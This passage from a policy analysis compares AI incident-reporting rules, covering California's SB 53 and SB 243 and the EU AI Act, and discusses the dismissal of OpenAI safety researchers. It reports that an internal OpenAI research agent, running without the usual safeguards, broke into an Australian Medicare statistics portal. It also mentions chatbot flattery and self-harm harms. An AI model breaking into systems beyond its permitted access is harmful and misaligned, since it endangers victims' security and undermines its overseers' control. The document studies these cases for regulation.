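Governor Gavin Newsom went further in September with an order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown.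 The state had not enacted them by early December, so the thresholds described above still applied.

New York and Illinois have copied California's general approach, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline speeds up required reports but doesn't make companies report incidents that fall below the threshold.

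### Harms that SB 53 leaves out

SB 53's definition of catastrophe counts casualties from a single incident, but most of the harms in the earlier cases were slow, scattered or subtle. If a chatbot fault led one user a day to serious self-injury, 365 people would be hurt in a year, and the developer would have nothing to report because no single incident came near 50 casualties. Damage to relationships doesn't count at all, even if a chatbot's flattery ends a few thousand friendships.

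The law does require developers to publish, with each new model, "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate" with them, but it doesn't require a person to read the messages. Brooks had a mechanism of this kind.

California's narrower SB 243, as signed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts would show a rise in crises that chatbots recognise, but not the harmful conversations they miss.

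The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes any that directly or indirectly leads to a single death or serious harm to one person's health. It also includes serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act has separate reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices.

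| | SB 53 | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers of the most capable models, by default those above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Companies that provide the system |
| Who receives the report | California Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities |
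| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Originally 2 August 2026; in May 2026 negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028 |

For general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to make a first report of an incident involving critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health.

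A death like Adam Raine's might therefore have to be reported in Europe, though SB 53 would not require it. But the company would first have to accept that its model may have led to the death, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also find the EU AI Act's definition of an incident somewhat ambiguous. Even if read broadly, the definition would exclude most of the conversations in the Claude study, because few of the harms there would count as serious damage to anyone's health.

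### The Medicare breach: 83 days before anyone told Australia

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia without the safeguards usually applied to public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament show that news of the breach was passed on slowly. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

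| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| From the internal record to an email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies | From 10 September | 9 days |

The first delay was in detecting the breach, which OpenAI found only when it looked back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The second delay is harder to excuse because by then its security team had documented the incident, though the team may have needed part of that time to establish what the agent had done.

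OpenAI eventually emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability", but also explained that an OpenAI model had made the server carry out instructions and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia staff didn't notice the email for about 36 hours, until their daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. OpenAI could have saved some of this time by telephoning the agency or writing directly to its head of cybersecurity, and the agency could have escalated the email sooner.

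SB 53's incident rule would almost certainly not have applied, because the agent caused no reported death or injury and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. If OpenAI assessed what the breach implied about catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI, it would have had to send California a summary of that assessment, normally within three months, but the summary would not have had to describe individual incidents. The statute lets California share incident reports with state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't mention sharing them with foreign governments, including those that are victims of an incident.

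If a broader law had required OpenAI to report within 15 days of discovering the breach on 12 August, its report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI made it. A five-day limit would have required the report 24 days earlier than OpenAI made it. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because both would run from discovery. A short deadline without a duty to monitor could even give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

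The EU duty might have covered a similar breach of a European health portal, though it's unclear how it applies to a version available only inside the company. Australia had no comparable rule. Wei and Heim list China, the EU, California and South Korea as the only places that had adopted such mandates for general-purpose AI by November 2025.

Australia plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare incident "completely unacceptable" but accepted that its direct effects were minor. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also covers how agencies escalate incidents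 and share information with each other, which needed review because nine days of the delay came after OpenAI had sent its email.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

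OpenAI was already subject to SB 53 when this happened. The three may well have been covered employees, depending on whether their work involved assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is less clear whether they made a protected report. METR is a private nonprofit, so it isn't on the law's list of recipients, and telling it about a danger would not by itself bring an employee under SB 53's protection. This gap is strange because the same law requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors to check for catastrophic risk, and those assessors depend on what the company's staff tell them.

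Public accounts don't show that any of the three researchers separately warned a manager that OpenAI was violating SB 53, for example by not following its own published safety framework. The law would have protected such a warning. If a researcher had shown that the warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information.

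OpenAI may have had legitimate grounds for dismissing the researchers. An outside evaluator can receive details of unreleased models and security weaknesses, and a company needs rules about who may share them. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge whether the researchers broke those rules and whether dismissal was proportionate.

The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, some later concerns will never be reported. SB 53's anonymous reporting would help some of their former colleagues, but not those whose job is to discuss the company's models with outsiders under their own names.

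### The case against broader duties

If companies had to report every harm and near miss, a regulator could receive more reports than it could handle. Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. At that rate, ten harmful incidents a year at AI companies would lead to about 3,000 reports, and spending one working day on each would occupy about 14 full-time analysts. But near misses also provide most of the lessons. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim describe, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a law limited to disasters would have excluded nearly all the incidents the staff could learn from.

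Individuals and companies also commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting incidents, and firms may write fewer documents if they expect a court to read them. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits, so it has good reason to be careful about what its staff put in writing. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it doesn't expressly keep them out of court. If it did, injured people would find it harder to prove what a company had known.

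Regulators also need staff who can understand the reports they receive. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society asked where the government's plan included such people and how anyone would know they were capable. California has the same problem on a larger scale. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, treats the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

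These are good reasons to define a duty carefully, but they don't show that the current threshold is right. Wei and Heim cite research finding that when American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Data breach complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Precise definitions matter at least as much as broad ones, because vague rules let a company argue that its case doesn't count.

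OpenAI's proposal to require reports when someone else's security is bypassed would cover the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches without requiring a report for every wrong answer. California could also require that the victim be notified directly, since the victim can fix the security hole. For near misses, Wei and Heim see more promise in voluntary reports like those that aviation staff send to NASA. They warn that this approach doesn't always work in other industries. When the US railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part.

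Broadening a company's internal reporting channel would cost a regulator much less. California could let any employee of a large developer anonymously report any serious harm to users, with the same monthly updates, and require the company to give its directors the reports grouped by subject. Staff would send in some trivial complaints, but the company would pay to sort them, and it knows its products better than the state does. Managers worried about lawsuits might still discourage staff from writing things down. But under such a rule, an employee with Jones's evidence could have got it to the directors without a public letter, and they could then have decided whether they agreed.
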